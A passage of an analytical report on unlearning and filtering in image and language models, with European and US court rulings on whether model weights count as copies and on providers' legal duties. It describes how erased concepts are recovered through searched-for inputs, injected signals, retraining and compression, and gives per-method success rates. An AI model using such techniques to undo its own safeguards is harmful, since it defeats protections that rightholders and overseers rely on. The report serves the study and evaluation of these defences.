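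Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which every change to the weights has a direction. Removal clears the weights along the directions that carried the concept, and later training pushes them along directions of its own. Let γ (gamma) measure the overlap between the two sets of directions, where 0 means that they are at right angles. Let α (alpha) measure how much of a half-finished picture is image rather than noise, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. The push G back into the cleared directions is then at least

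G ≥ 2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

For a noisy picture with α = 0.19 and an overlap of γ = 0.04, the push is at least 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36. This lower bound is zero only if the overlap is exactly zero or the picture contains no noise. A real model has so many directions that some accidental overlap is likely, even if the new pictures are unrelated to the old ones. The proof covers only this simplified model, so the same bound may not hold for real image generators.

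Each new removal also changes the model's weights, so handling requests one at a time risks damaging earlier removals. George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, found that most existing methods collapsed after three to five removals in a row, with concepts close to the removed ones degrading most. Their own method, LACU, stayed stable over ten removals. They also list the return of previously removed concepts among the known failures of sequential removal.

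Language models can also recover removed content. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used five common unlearning methods to remove a set of facts from a version of Llama 3.2, then retrained it on a small portion of them. The model also recovered a substantial part of the other facts, which were not in the retraining data, so it must have retained something of them. The paper also tested retraining on 1,000 general instructions, which is closer to what a well-meaning customer would do.

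*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares this behaviour with that of a model retrained from scratch without the text. The retrained model should not start reproducing the text after harmless fine-tuning, because it never learned it, but unlearned models tend to. Whether the text returns after such training is therefore a useful sign of whether it was removed or only suppressed.

A company that fine-tunes a published model may not know what the original developer removed. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer must erase a concept permanently, or whether responsibility passes to the company that accidentally revives it. Their experiments show that accidental revival can happen, but they cannot determine who should be responsible for it.

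### Compression that cancels an edit

Developers often compress a model by quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision to save memory. A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values. Unlearning methods usually change each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. Suppose the allowed values are 0.25 apart, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48. Compression rounds both numbers to 0.5, so the edited weight becomes identical to the unedited one.

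The 2024 study of quantisation measured this effect in language models. With methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, which rose to 83% after compression to 4 bits. One method seemed unaffected by compression, but only because it had ruined the model.

More recent methods do much better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tests the MASC method on a benchmark of news articles and books, and compares it with a model retrained without them. On the benchmark's score for word-for-word memorisation of the books, the original model scored 94.0 after 4-bit compression, the retrained model 14.0 and the MASC model 0.9. For the news articles, the MASC model's score rose from 1.1 to 5.8 after compression, still well below the retrained model's 20.1. Its score for knowledge of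 the news articles rose by more than 9 points, to 28.8, but the retrained model scored 35.4.

*KUDA* (2026) also found no consistent recovery after 8-bit or 4-bit compression, though the 4-bit models became somewhat less useful. Protecting against recovery after compression can reduce usefulness much more. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), a model edited with a standard method scored 75.6 for memorisation of the books after compression, close to the unedited model's 85.3. Adding an existing safeguard called SURE reduced this to 16.4, but the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 51.3 to 35.5. The paper's own method reduced recovery without a comparable loss.

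These experiments all involve text, so they don't establish how edited image models respond to compression. For language models, though, the failure found in 2024 now looks avoidable. Developers can also detect it easily by rerunning the same tests on the compressed version before releasing it.

### Deliberate recovery by someone with the weights

A model that no longer draws dogs might have lost the ability, or it might have learned to draw something else when a prompt mentions them. The output alone doesn't show which, because even an unedited model draws a coherent picture when given a string of random letters.

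Lu and colleagues call the two possibilities destruction-based removal and guidance-based avoidance. To tell them apart, they removed ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and tested each edited model in several ways. One test used textual inversion to search for an input that would bring the concept back. In another, the original model began a picture and the edited model finished it. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts that should have survived.

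| Method | Prompt with the name | Searched-for input | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

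With an ordinary prompt, all seven methods appear to work. With an input found by searching for one that brings the concept back, the concept returns in 71% of UCE's images and under 1% of those from gradient ascent, a method that reverses normal training on pictures of the concept. UCE had best withstood harmless fine-tuning, but it did not withstand this deliberate attempt to recover the concept. The methods that resisted the search better did more damage to the model's other abilities. After gradient ascent or STEREO, the model could draw unrelated concepts only a little more than half the time.

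Even these more robust methods may not have destroyed the concept. The Task Vector model resisted the input found by searching, but when Lu and colleagues gave it Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* with part of the picture masked, it filled in the gap recognisably. Adding extra noise during image generation sometimes made models that had withstood the searches generate a church again. *SoK*, a review of unlearning for language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), also discusses evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it.

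Textual inversion uses pictures of the concept, and a half-made picture already contains part of it, so these tests may introduce some of the content they detect. The masked-picture test is especially vulnerable because the classifier examined the whole image, including the part the researchers had provided.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, added a small part of the original model's internal signal for a concept to the edited model, without changing the prompts or weights. They tested six erasure methods and 13 concepts, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough usable images. They counted a concept as recovered if it appeared at least 20 percentage points more often than with a random signal of the same kind and a statistical test supported the difference.

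By this standard, the concept returned in 40 of the 67 combinations. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28, copyrighted characters and logos in 9 of 20, and art styles in only 5 of 19. How often individual characters returned depended heavily on the removal method. Spider-Man appeared in 55% of the test images after UCE and 3% after MACE. Star Wars stormtroopers appeared in 78% after ESD-x and 31% after MACE. Pikachu never appeared in more than 25%.

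The total of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the test and took the better result for each combination. Alone, the versions recovered 22 and 37 concepts. In a fresh test on cats removed with UCE, the added signal succeeded in 7 of 48 images and the random one in none, which fell short of the researchers' own threshold. In a small trial on FLUX, a newer image model, the added signal succeeded 11 of 48 times and the random one 8 times. Failure to recover a concept doesn't prove it was removed, since another type of signal revived the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner much better than the main test did.

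Someone who has the model's weights can also retrain it on pictures of the removed concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that concepts removed with ESD and UCE reappeared in high quality after a little of this retraining. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), golf balls removed with ESD-u came back after fine-tuning on only 50 pictures. ESD-x was about four times as robust, and Receler lasted longest. Van Gogh's style took longer to return than golf balls did, which the paper attributes to styles being spread over more of the model's weights.

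*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested six methods of removing Van Gogh's style by retraining each model to restore it. After retraining, the share of images without the style fell from 92% to 72.5% for AdvUnlearn and from 99% to zero for CeFlune, which had been the most effective method before retraining. ESD, UCE and two other methods ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. A high initial success rate is therefore weak evidence of how long a removal will last once other people can change the weights.

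### How long data filtering lasts

A model that never saw the unwanted material has less hidden knowledge to revive. The best measurements of how well filtering holds up against retraining come from language models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a strictly filtered model with one that had learned a subject and then unlearned it through RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal response to chosen material. Researchers retrained both on the subject until each matched a model trained without filtering, which took 50 steps for the unlearned model and 350 for the filtered one.

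The size of filtering's advantage over RMU depends on the experiment. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures how much text a person would need to restore a dangerous capability in a model with 1.8 billion weights. A model trained with whole documents filtered out needed 1.5 times as much text as an RMU model, and one trained with individual words or word fragments filtered out needed 13 times as much. Larger models were easier to retrain relative to the computing power spent on training them. This weakened RMU faster than filtering, so the gap grew with model size.

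Developers can also combine the approaches. In *DETER* (2026), researchers filtered documents and also trained the model against the unwanted subject at intervals while it was still learning everything else. At every model size they tested, models trained this way were more than twice as resistant to later retraining as those treated with filtering alone or with RMU, and their other abilities suffered little.

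These results don't directly apply to a film studio's complaint. A field of knowledge appears mainly in documents about that field, but a character appears in many kinds of pictures, so a filtered image model may still produce the character, as CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't satisfy a later complaint unless the developer retrains the model.

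Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. *Pristine Models* (2026) divided an image model's training data into safe and unsafe parts and chose ten materials that were common in the unsafe part but rare in the safe one. It then tested models on pictures of dogs made of those materials, scored against high-quality references. A model trained on all the data scored 0.771, and one trained only on the safe part scored 0.689. The paper's proposed design, which keeps the unsafe examples but controls what the shared part of the model learns from them, scored 0.740, recovering more than half of the loss.

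### Hosted and open-weight models

M-ErasureBench directly measures how much access to the weights helps recover removed content. With ordinary text prompts, removed objects appeared in no more than 26.5% of images under any of the three removal methods. When Weng and colleagues had access to the weights and started from learned inputs or from noise computed from a picture of the object, the rate exceeded 90% for methods without training against hostile prompts. Some of that increase comes from the picture, but someone trying to recover a character would normally have pictures of it.

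Weng and colleagues also tested a safeguard called IRECE, which finds the part of an unfinished picture where the removed object is forming and replaces it with noise. This reduced the object's return by up to 40% in their hardest test. Like a filter, it protects only copies of the model whose operators choose to run it.

A hosted provider can prevent most accidental recovery because it controls later training and compression and can test each new version before release. If it lets customers fine-tune private copies on its servers, it has to test those too. Its filters still have to catch descriptions that avoid a character's name and uploaded photographs such as the classmate's.

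All four kinds of recovery can affect an open-weight model, and the developer may never find out. A company might download the model, fine-tune it on its own products and compress it for a phone, and at either stage the model could regain the ability to depict a removed celebrity. The developer can guard against this only before release, by choosing sturdier removal methods and testing the model under likely kinds of fine-tuning and compression.

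The evidence for hosted services is less direct. Most of the image experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model that researchers can download, and tested it without the filters that a commercial service would add. They show the effect of editing the weights alone, but they don't measure how often a service that combines an edited model with prompt and image filters still produces images of Darth Vader.

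## Whether model weights count as a copy of the work

A provider can use a filter to stop its chatbot from printing a song lyric, but the lyric may still be in the weights. If the law treats those weights as a copy, the infringement continues however well the filter works, and only changing or deleting the weights could end it. If the weights are not a copy, the rightholder has to object to the copies the developer made for training or to particular outputs, and a filter can address only the outputs.

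Two European courts ruled on the question a week apart in November 2025 and reached opposite results.

### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court's judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats it as undisputed that OpenAI had trained its models on all nine. GEMA's lawyers asked versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were, and then asked for the chorus or a verse. Without searching the web, the chatbot answered with altered versions of the lyrics.

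OpenAI replied that its weights reflect relationships between tokens across the whole training set and contain no particular text. It said the probabilities that produce a lyric arise only when a user enters a prompt. It also accused GEMA of provoking the results by testing prompts repeatedly and by creating custom versions of the chatbot whose instructions described them as experts who could reproduce lyrics in full.

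The court compared the outputs with the original lyrics and concluded that the models had memorised them. Under German law, a reproduction is a physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or indirectly. The court held that the weights met this test, even though the lyrics were spread across them with no identifiable block of data for each song. Its central finding was that the lyrics are "reproducibly fixed in the models", as translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The judges thought it unnecessary to decide how memorisation works in detail.

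OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis. The court accepted that it covers copies made while assembling training material but refused to extend it to copies inside the model. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI*, a commentary on the ruling, concludes that developers may train on lawfully accessible works whose owners have not opted out, provided the works do not end up in the weights.

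The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. A user who provokes a particular output can take over responsibility for it, but the judges did not think simple questions about a song had this effect.

The resulting order has two parts. The first forbids OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models, "as happened in models 4 and 4o", and the second forbids it from reproducing them or making them available in the chatbot's answers. Each violation can cost up to €250,000. A perfect output filter would satisfy the second part, but OpenAI would still be in breach of the first.

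OpenAI had told the court that no one could completely rule out such outputs, because it could not undo training and current research offered no way to unlearn a particular text. But once the court had found a copy in the weights, this claim implied that OpenAI could remove the copy only by giving up the model or training another. The claim was also broader than later evidence supports, since newer methods such as MASC can suppress word-for-word memorisation of particular books.

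### From lyrics to melodies

The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won most of its case against Suno, an American company whose service turns short prompts into songs. According to Conventus Law, GEMA's lawyers entered the lyrics, a style and a title for six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and the service returned recognisable versions of the original melodies. The prompts contained nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. Since the same words could be set to different music, the court reasoned that the melodies must have come from the model.

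Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of its training data. The court replied that GEMA had alleged the storage of only six songs. The court also did not require an exact copy, reasoning that an audio model discards detail by design and that what matters is which parts of the work the model keeps. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which omits sounds that people cannot hear, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file.

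Some prompts had to be repeated unchanged up to 176 times before a match appeared. The judges did not think repetition steered the model, because the input and the weights stayed the same, and they held that a copy need not play back reliably. This part of the reasoning is easier to challenge than the rest. A long melody is very unlikely to arise by chance, so even one match in 176 attempts is good evidence that the model learned the tune. But it gives weaker support to the comparison with an MP3, which plays the song every time.

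The court also held that offering the model to the public was itself an infringement, because the service kept memorised songs ready for retrieval. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the mining exception does not cover training on protected works at all. A developer who argues that removal is technically impossible therefore risks losing the mining exception as a defence for training as well.

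The judgment's treatment of partial, lossy copying could matter for characters, since a model may contain Darth Vader's distinctive features without containing any single picture of him. The chamber has not considered a character and would still have to decide whether those features are protected expression or a general idea. Its statement that the content taken matters more than the amount would help a studio argue for protection.

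### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image model Stable Diffusion. In its judgment of 4 November 2025, the High Court considered a narrower question than the Munich court did. Getty could not prove that the model was trained in the United Kingdom, where the training copies could have counted as infringements. Its remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an article that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy".

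English law can treat an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. The law firm William Fry's analysis, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that Getty relied on this rule to argue that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights involved copying Getty's photographs. On this argument, the model could be an infringing copy even if it had retained none of the photographs, and Getty did not claim that it stored them.

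The judge agreed with Getty that an "article" could be intangible, but rejected the rest of its argument. In the passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), she found that the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, and that they neither were an infringing copy nor stored one. She called Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived". It was not enough that Stability had copied the photographs while making the model.

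Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports evidence that Stability had used Getty's works in training, probably in the United States. The court treated downloads of the weights in the United Kingdom as importation. It also found that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have known or had reason to know it, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermark appeared in outputs. Getty therefore lost its copyright claim because the weights were not an infringing copy, and not because of how Stability distributed them.

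Getty had limited success under trade mark law over those watermarks, for a small number of images from older versions of the model. This finding concerned Getty's marks on the outputs, so the judge did not have to find that the weights contained any photograph.

### Why Getty dropped its output claims

Getty also claimed that particular prompts produced infringing pictures, but it dropped this claim before judgment. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, from a British technology law society, reports that Getty did so after Stability blocked the prompts. Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, instead links the withdrawal of both the training and output claims to the lack of evidence that training took place in the UK.

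SCL's explanation fits the output claim better. The place of training matters for copies made in training, but a picture delivered to a user in London can infringe British copyright wherever the model was trained. By blocking the prompts, Stability also gave Getty much of what an injunction against those outputs would have. Getty gave up the training claim because the evidence on location was weak, and that weakness may also have made the rest of the case less worth pursuing.

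The case shows that a targeted prompt filter can remove the practical reason for a claim about specific outputs. But no judge ruled that such filters satisfy copyright law. Nor did any judge assess how well the block worked, whether rewording prompts could get around it, or whether it would have reduced damages for earlier outputs. A block on Stability's own service also could not affect downloaded copies of the weights.

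### How far the two courts disagree

Getty did not ask the High Court to find memorised photographs, whereas GEMA based its case on showing memorised lyrics. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, summarises the English holding as a conclusion, based on the evidence, that the weights never contained infringing copies. The different outcomes therefore partly reflect what each claimant set out to prove. A photographer who could get a model to return one of her own pictures with a simple prompt would bring a different case from Getty's before an English court.

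TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a legal blog post, accepts that models can memorise text but objects to the Munich court's use of the word "storage". It points out that copyright gives authors a right over reproduction but not over memorisation. On this view, infringement occurs when the lyric appears on a user's screen, so a filter that stops it from appearing prevents the infringement.

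Cooper and Grimmelmann take the opposing position, that a memorised work is in the model whether or not anyone has prompted it. American copyright law gives this view some support, because its definition of a copy covers a material object from which people can perceive the work "with the aid of a machine or device". An MP3 file needs a player to turn its numbers into sound, and the software that runs a language model has a similar role.

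If a model is given only a song's title and returns several verses without searching the web, most of the information in those verses must have come from its weights. The title contains too little to determine them, which answers the possible objection that the prompt creates the lyric. This argument weakens as the prompt supplies more of the work, and it fails when the work is a photograph the user uploaded.

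In its 2025 report on training, the U.S. Copyright Office reasoned that when a model produces a close copy of a training example that the prompt did not supply, the expression must exist in some form in the weights. It saw a strong argument that copying those weights then involves the owner's reproduction right. The answer depends on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression from the particular work, so one model could be a copy of a famous song but not of an obscure one. The report is influential but does not bind judges, and American courts have yet to settle the point. Taylor Wessing notes that the 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v Meta*, a case brought by authors, does not analyze whether weights are copies. The Munich court in the Suno case applied American law to the training and also left the status of the weights open.

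*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, disputes the evidence behind the Munich approach. It doubts that a 25-word chorus or a few lines can establish that a model is a copy, since memorised text results from many weights acting together with the model's general language ability. It also cites an estimate that language models store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights could hold 450 megabytes, which is a tiny share of a modern training set but enough for about 300,000 lyrics of 1,500 characters each. Limited capacity is therefore weak evidence about whether a model kept one popular song. The objection about short fragments is more persuasive, because a short or formulaic line could come from general language patterns, and the copyright owner would also need to show that the fragment is protected.

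In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń argues that treating memorisation as infringement undermines the text and data mining exceptions and favours closed models over open ones. He also considers it technically impossible to remove memorised content selectively, which would make the usual remedies difficult to apply. These are reasons for legislators or higher courts to limit the rule, but they do not disprove that a model which can return a whole lyric has retained it.

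### Appeals and the Court of Justice

None of these rulings is final. OpenAI's case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the Bavarian state database's copy of the judgment (LG München I, 2025), updated in 2026, still gives no date for an appeal decision. Suno can also appeal. In Britain, Hogan Lovells lists Getty's appeal as pending. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), Getty was about to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable for infringement in the United Kingdom.

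The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the law for all member states, but its first case on generative AI may not do so. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the training questions. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), he reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of press publications, which is what the publisher's right covers.

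*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) nevertheless discusses training at length, including the status of "the trained model in itself". Szpunar describes some of his views on these hypothetical questions as provisional. The Court was still deliberating in late November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. If it follows his advice, no European ruling will confirm or overturn the German court's Munich approach for now.

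### The argument that nothing cures unlawful training

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that unlearning cannot resolve such a claim against a developer. They assume that unlearning or filtering works perfectly, so that the system's outputs have exactly the same probabilities as those of a model retrained without the disputed works. Even then, they contend, the developer remains liable, because liability depends on how the developer obtained and used the data.

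Utsunomiya and colleagues start from the premise that training on protected works without permission infringes copyright. They point out that collecting works means storing copies, and that training repeatedly loads those copies into a computer's memory. This is copying, but a statutory exception or fair use can make it lawful. They argue that generative models compete with the works they learn from, which weakens a fair use defence, and that an unlawful source or an ignored opt-out can defeat an exception. Their argument is strongest where a developer used pirated files, and it does not establish that all unlicensed training is unlawful.

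Outputs can also affect whether the training was lawful. An American judge in *Bartz v Anthropic* indicated that the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed, so a safeguard that prevents infringing outputs may support a fair use defence. This undermines the paper's claim that compliance depends on the data's history and not on outputs, but not its weaker claim that later measures cannot undo an infringement.

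Utsunomiya and colleagues argue convincingly that copying is a completed act. A developer who unlawfully downloads a book and later deletes it has still infringed. They compare this to returning stolen property, which may reduce the thief's punishment but does not erase the theft. They accept that filters added later may limit damages.

They extend the point to training, arguing that the infringement is complete once the weights reflect the "expressive value" of the work. This conclusion is hasty, because a model may gain from a novel's grammar, facts or general style without retaining any protected passage. The English judge in Getty's case drew this distinction when she described the weights as the product of learned patterns.

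Their claim that the weights remain an infringing copy after mitigation has a similar gap. They argue that weights meet the fixation requirement because they are stable files, and that someone could still recover the works with a machine. But a file's stability does not show that it contains a particular work. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their assumption of perfect unlearning. If an edited model has the same output probabilities as a model that never saw a lyric, no prompt will recover that lyric more often from the edited model.

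The assumption leaves room for hidden traces, because two models can respond identically to every prompt and still behave differently once someone changes their weights. Compressing language models, for example, has restored much of the knowledge that some unlearning methods had seemed to remove. A court that asks whether a work can be recovered by technical means could therefore find a copy in a model that passes every ordinary test. The paper's conclusion is much easier to accept for a filter, because a filter leaves the original weights unchanged.

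In support, the paper cites *Micro Star v FormGen*, a 1998 American ruling about files that told a computer game how to build new levels. The appeal court treated the resulting game displays as unauthorised derivative works, partly because the files described them in exact detail. The comparison suits a model that returns a memorised lyric word for word, but is less apt for one that can draw many villains in black armour, only some of which resemble Darth Vader.

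Even where copyright law allows the copying, a developer may be liable for breaking a licence that limits data to academic research, or for breaking a website's enforceable terms against automated collection. Unlearning would not undo that breach either. Whether there was a breach depends on the terms and on whether they bound the developer, so this argument applies to particular sources and not to web data in general.

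Finally, Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that removal lets the developer keep the profits it gained by training on unlicensed work. A company that trained on unlicensed journalism may have saved licensing fees and reached the market sooner, and deleting the articles afterwards doesn't undo those advantages. Courts can order an infringer to surrender profits, but the American authority the paper relies on limits this to profits attributable to the infringement. It would be difficult to prove how much of a model's income comes from nine lyrics or one newspaper.

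The paper recommends that developers save versions of a model during training, so that they can go back to one saved before a disputed source was added and continue training without it. This would not undo the earlier copying, but it could produce a model with no copy of the source, and so end any infringement that consisted of keeping the work in the weights.

### What removal changes in court

A claim can concern past copying, a copy still in the weights, or outputs users may obtain in future. The table assumes that the training copies were unlawful and that the court accepts that weights can be a copy.

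| Measure | Past training copies | Copy in the weights | Future outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Liability remains | Copy remains | Stops the outputs it catches |
| Weight editing | Liability remains | Ends the copy only if the work is gone and not merely hidden | Reduces them, subject to recovery |
| Retraining without the work, and deleting the old model | Liability remains | Ends it, unless other files contain the work | Stops most reproductions of a specific text, but a character may persist |

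If a court follows the English ruling, the middle column does not apply unless the claimant proves that the model stores the work. Where it does not apply, an effective filter addresses everything except past liability.

Removal can still limit damages. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to disclose the extent of its infringements and the revenue from them, and for one of the two companies the period covered starts with ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Removing the lyrics would stop that period from growing. In the United States, an eligible owner can choose statutory damages, which normally run from $750 to $30,000 for each work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Later removal does not change the number of works infringed, but a court may consider the developer's conduct when setting the amount. A court is also more likely to find wilful infringement if the developer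 keeps offering a model after learning that it reproduces a work.

The effect of removal on an injunction depends more on the country. OpenAI had withdrawn model 4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, yet the court's order in November still covered it. German courts usually presume that an infringer may repeat the act unless it gives a binding undertaking backed by a penalty, so withdrawing a model or removing a lyric is not normally enough without one. In the United States, a claimant seeking an injunction has to show, among other things, harm that money cannot repair, and evidence that the work no longer appears in outputs would weaken that claim. But American judges may also order the destruction of infringing copies, so whether the work remains in the weights could determine whether they can order the model itself destroyed.

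After an injunction, the parties may dispute whether it covers later versions of the model. Conventus Law reports that the Suno ruling leaves this question open for versions after 3.5 and 4, to be decided in enforcement proceedings. GEMA could repeat its simple prompts on a new version, and a match would be strong evidence of a continuing breach. Finding no match would help Suno, but it would not show whether the melody had been removed from the model or was only harder to extract.

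An open-weight developer has a further problem if the weights are a copy, because each download creates another one that the developer cannot recall.

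## Duties of result, duties on notice and duties of reasonable care

OpenAI told the Munich court that no one could completely rule out a chatbot printing a memorised lyric, and the experiments on recovery suggest that few developers could promise otherwise. Whether an imperfect safeguard is good enough depends on whether the provider has a duty to prevent an outcome, respond to a complaint or take sensible precautions. A provider can meet one of these duties and breach another with the same safeguard.

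### Three kinds of duty

A provider breaches a duty of result whenever the forbidden outcome occurs, however careful it was. American copyright law imposes this kind of duty on anyone who makes an infringing copy, since innocent intent can reduce the damages but is no defence. The Munich order that forbids OpenAI to reproduce nine lyrics in ChatGPT's answers has the same form, because it prohibits an outcome and leaves the method to OpenAI.

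A duty on notice begins when a provider learns of specific unlawful material, usually from a complaint. To prove a breach, a claimant must show that the provider had adequate notice of a particular item and failed to act on it in time.

A duty of reasonable care requires a provider to take the precautions that a careful provider in its position would take. A provider that takes them does not breach the duty, even if its model still produces a forbidden picture. If it omits one, a regulator may be able to act before anyone suffers harm. In a private lawsuit, the claimant normally also has to show that the omission caused the harm.

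Suppose an image service receives 10,000 requests a day that would produce pictures of Darth Vader, and its filter blocks 99% of them. The remaining 100 pictures get through. If the provider owes a duty of result, the first picture breaches it, and having blocked 9,900 requests is no defence. US statutory damages are set per work infringed, not per copy, so one picture can expose the provider to the same range of damages as a hundred.

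Under a duty on notice, the filter's 99% success rate may not matter. Until Disney complains, the provider would not be in breach even if it had no filter. But if Disney complains about a picture in the service's public gallery and the provider leaves it there, the provider is in breach however good its filter is. The success rate matters only if the law also requires stay-down, which means the provider must stop the same material from reappearing.

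The filter may well satisfy a duty of reasonable care, but that depends on more than the percentage. 99% is a poor result if all 100 pictures came from one well-known phrase that the provider could have blocked in a minute, but it may be a good one if they came from users who had each spent hours trying to get around the filter.

The duties differ least for song lyrics. A lyric's text is fixed, so the provider can compare each answer with it, and a careful one should catch nearly every copy.

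A duty on notice helps the classmate little, because the altered picture doesn't exist until a user makes it, and a complaint about one picture doesn't help the provider identify the next one. A duty of result would protect her best in theory, but the provider can't tell from an uploaded photograph whether she agreed to the change. A duty of reasonable care could require the provider to refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, which it can do without knowing who she is.

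### Who makes the output

Direct liability is liability for one's own infringement, and secondary liability is liability for someone else's. The US Supreme Court defined two forms of secondary copyright liability in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). A party is contributorily liable if it intentionally induces or encourages another's infringement. It is vicariously liable if it profits from the infringement and declines to use a right to stop or limit it, even if it did not initially know about the infringement.

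The kind of duty therefore depends on who makes the copy when a service returns a picture of Darth Vader. If the provider makes it, the provider owes a duty of result. If the user makes it, the provider is liable only under the narrower rules on secondary liability, which require that the user infringed. The user may not have infringed. Bogen and colleagues think a court would be unlikely to hold someone liable for generating a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeping it private.

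Providers can argue that the user chooses the subject, writes the prompt and starts the process, much like someone using a photocopier. In 2008, a federal appeals court in New York accepted a similar argument about a cable company's remote video recorder. It held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy, although the company owned and housed the machine.

The comparison is weaker when the user hasn't chosen the protected work. A person who records a film has chosen that film, but the user who typed "Superhero fight scene" into Midjourney did not ask for any particular studio's character, and the model supplied the character's appearance. The Munich court reasoned similarly when it held OpenAI responsible for lyrics its model produced in response to simple questions. The argument for blaming the user is stronger when the user uploads the protected picture or tries dozens of descriptions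 to get past a filter.

Retraining a model without the studio's pictures may reduce the number of infringing pictures it produces without giving the provider a defence for those that remain. Independent creation is a defence to copyright infringement, so a provider facing a direct claim might argue that a retrained model that still draws the character does so independently of the studio's work. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because the training data may still contain the character in other copies and derivative works, such as photographs of people in costume.

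American courts have let claims about outputs proceed but have not settled who makes the outputs. In October 2025, the judge in the music publishers' case against Anthropic found it plausible that the company knew its model Claude was giving users their song lyrics and profited from it, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The claims that Anthropic was secondarily liable for users' infringement therefore survived. In December 2025, a New York judge also let the publisher Ziff Davis pursue a claim against OpenAI over infringing outputs, according to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). Both orders decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim.

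### Napster and the demand for zero

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music files from one another's computers. The files stayed on users' computers, but Napster ran the central index they used to search for songs. Record companies sued, and in 2001 a federal appeals court held that an operator contributes to infringement if it learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to remove it. The ruling, summarised in the Internet Law Treatise's *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster Inc*, is an early American version of a duty on notice.

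The resulting injunction required the record companies to supply, for each song, the artist, the title, proof of ownership and the name of at least one file containing it. Napster then had to search its index continually and block every file containing that song, and both sides had to look for variations in spelling. Napster's filter relied on file names, so users got past it by renaming files. After three months of monitoring, the trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, found that Napster was not complying.

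Napster switched to a filter that recognised the audio itself. The filter reportedly blocked 99.4% of the songs, but at a hearing on 11 July 2001, Patel ruled that even this was insufficient and ordered the file-sharing service to stay offline. According to Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?*, Napster's lawyer also cited an error rate of 0.02%, based on 174 copyrighted titles found among 950,000 files. According to the Associated Press report by Harris (2001), *Judge orders Napster offline*, Napster offered to block more than 99%, but the judge insisted on 100%.

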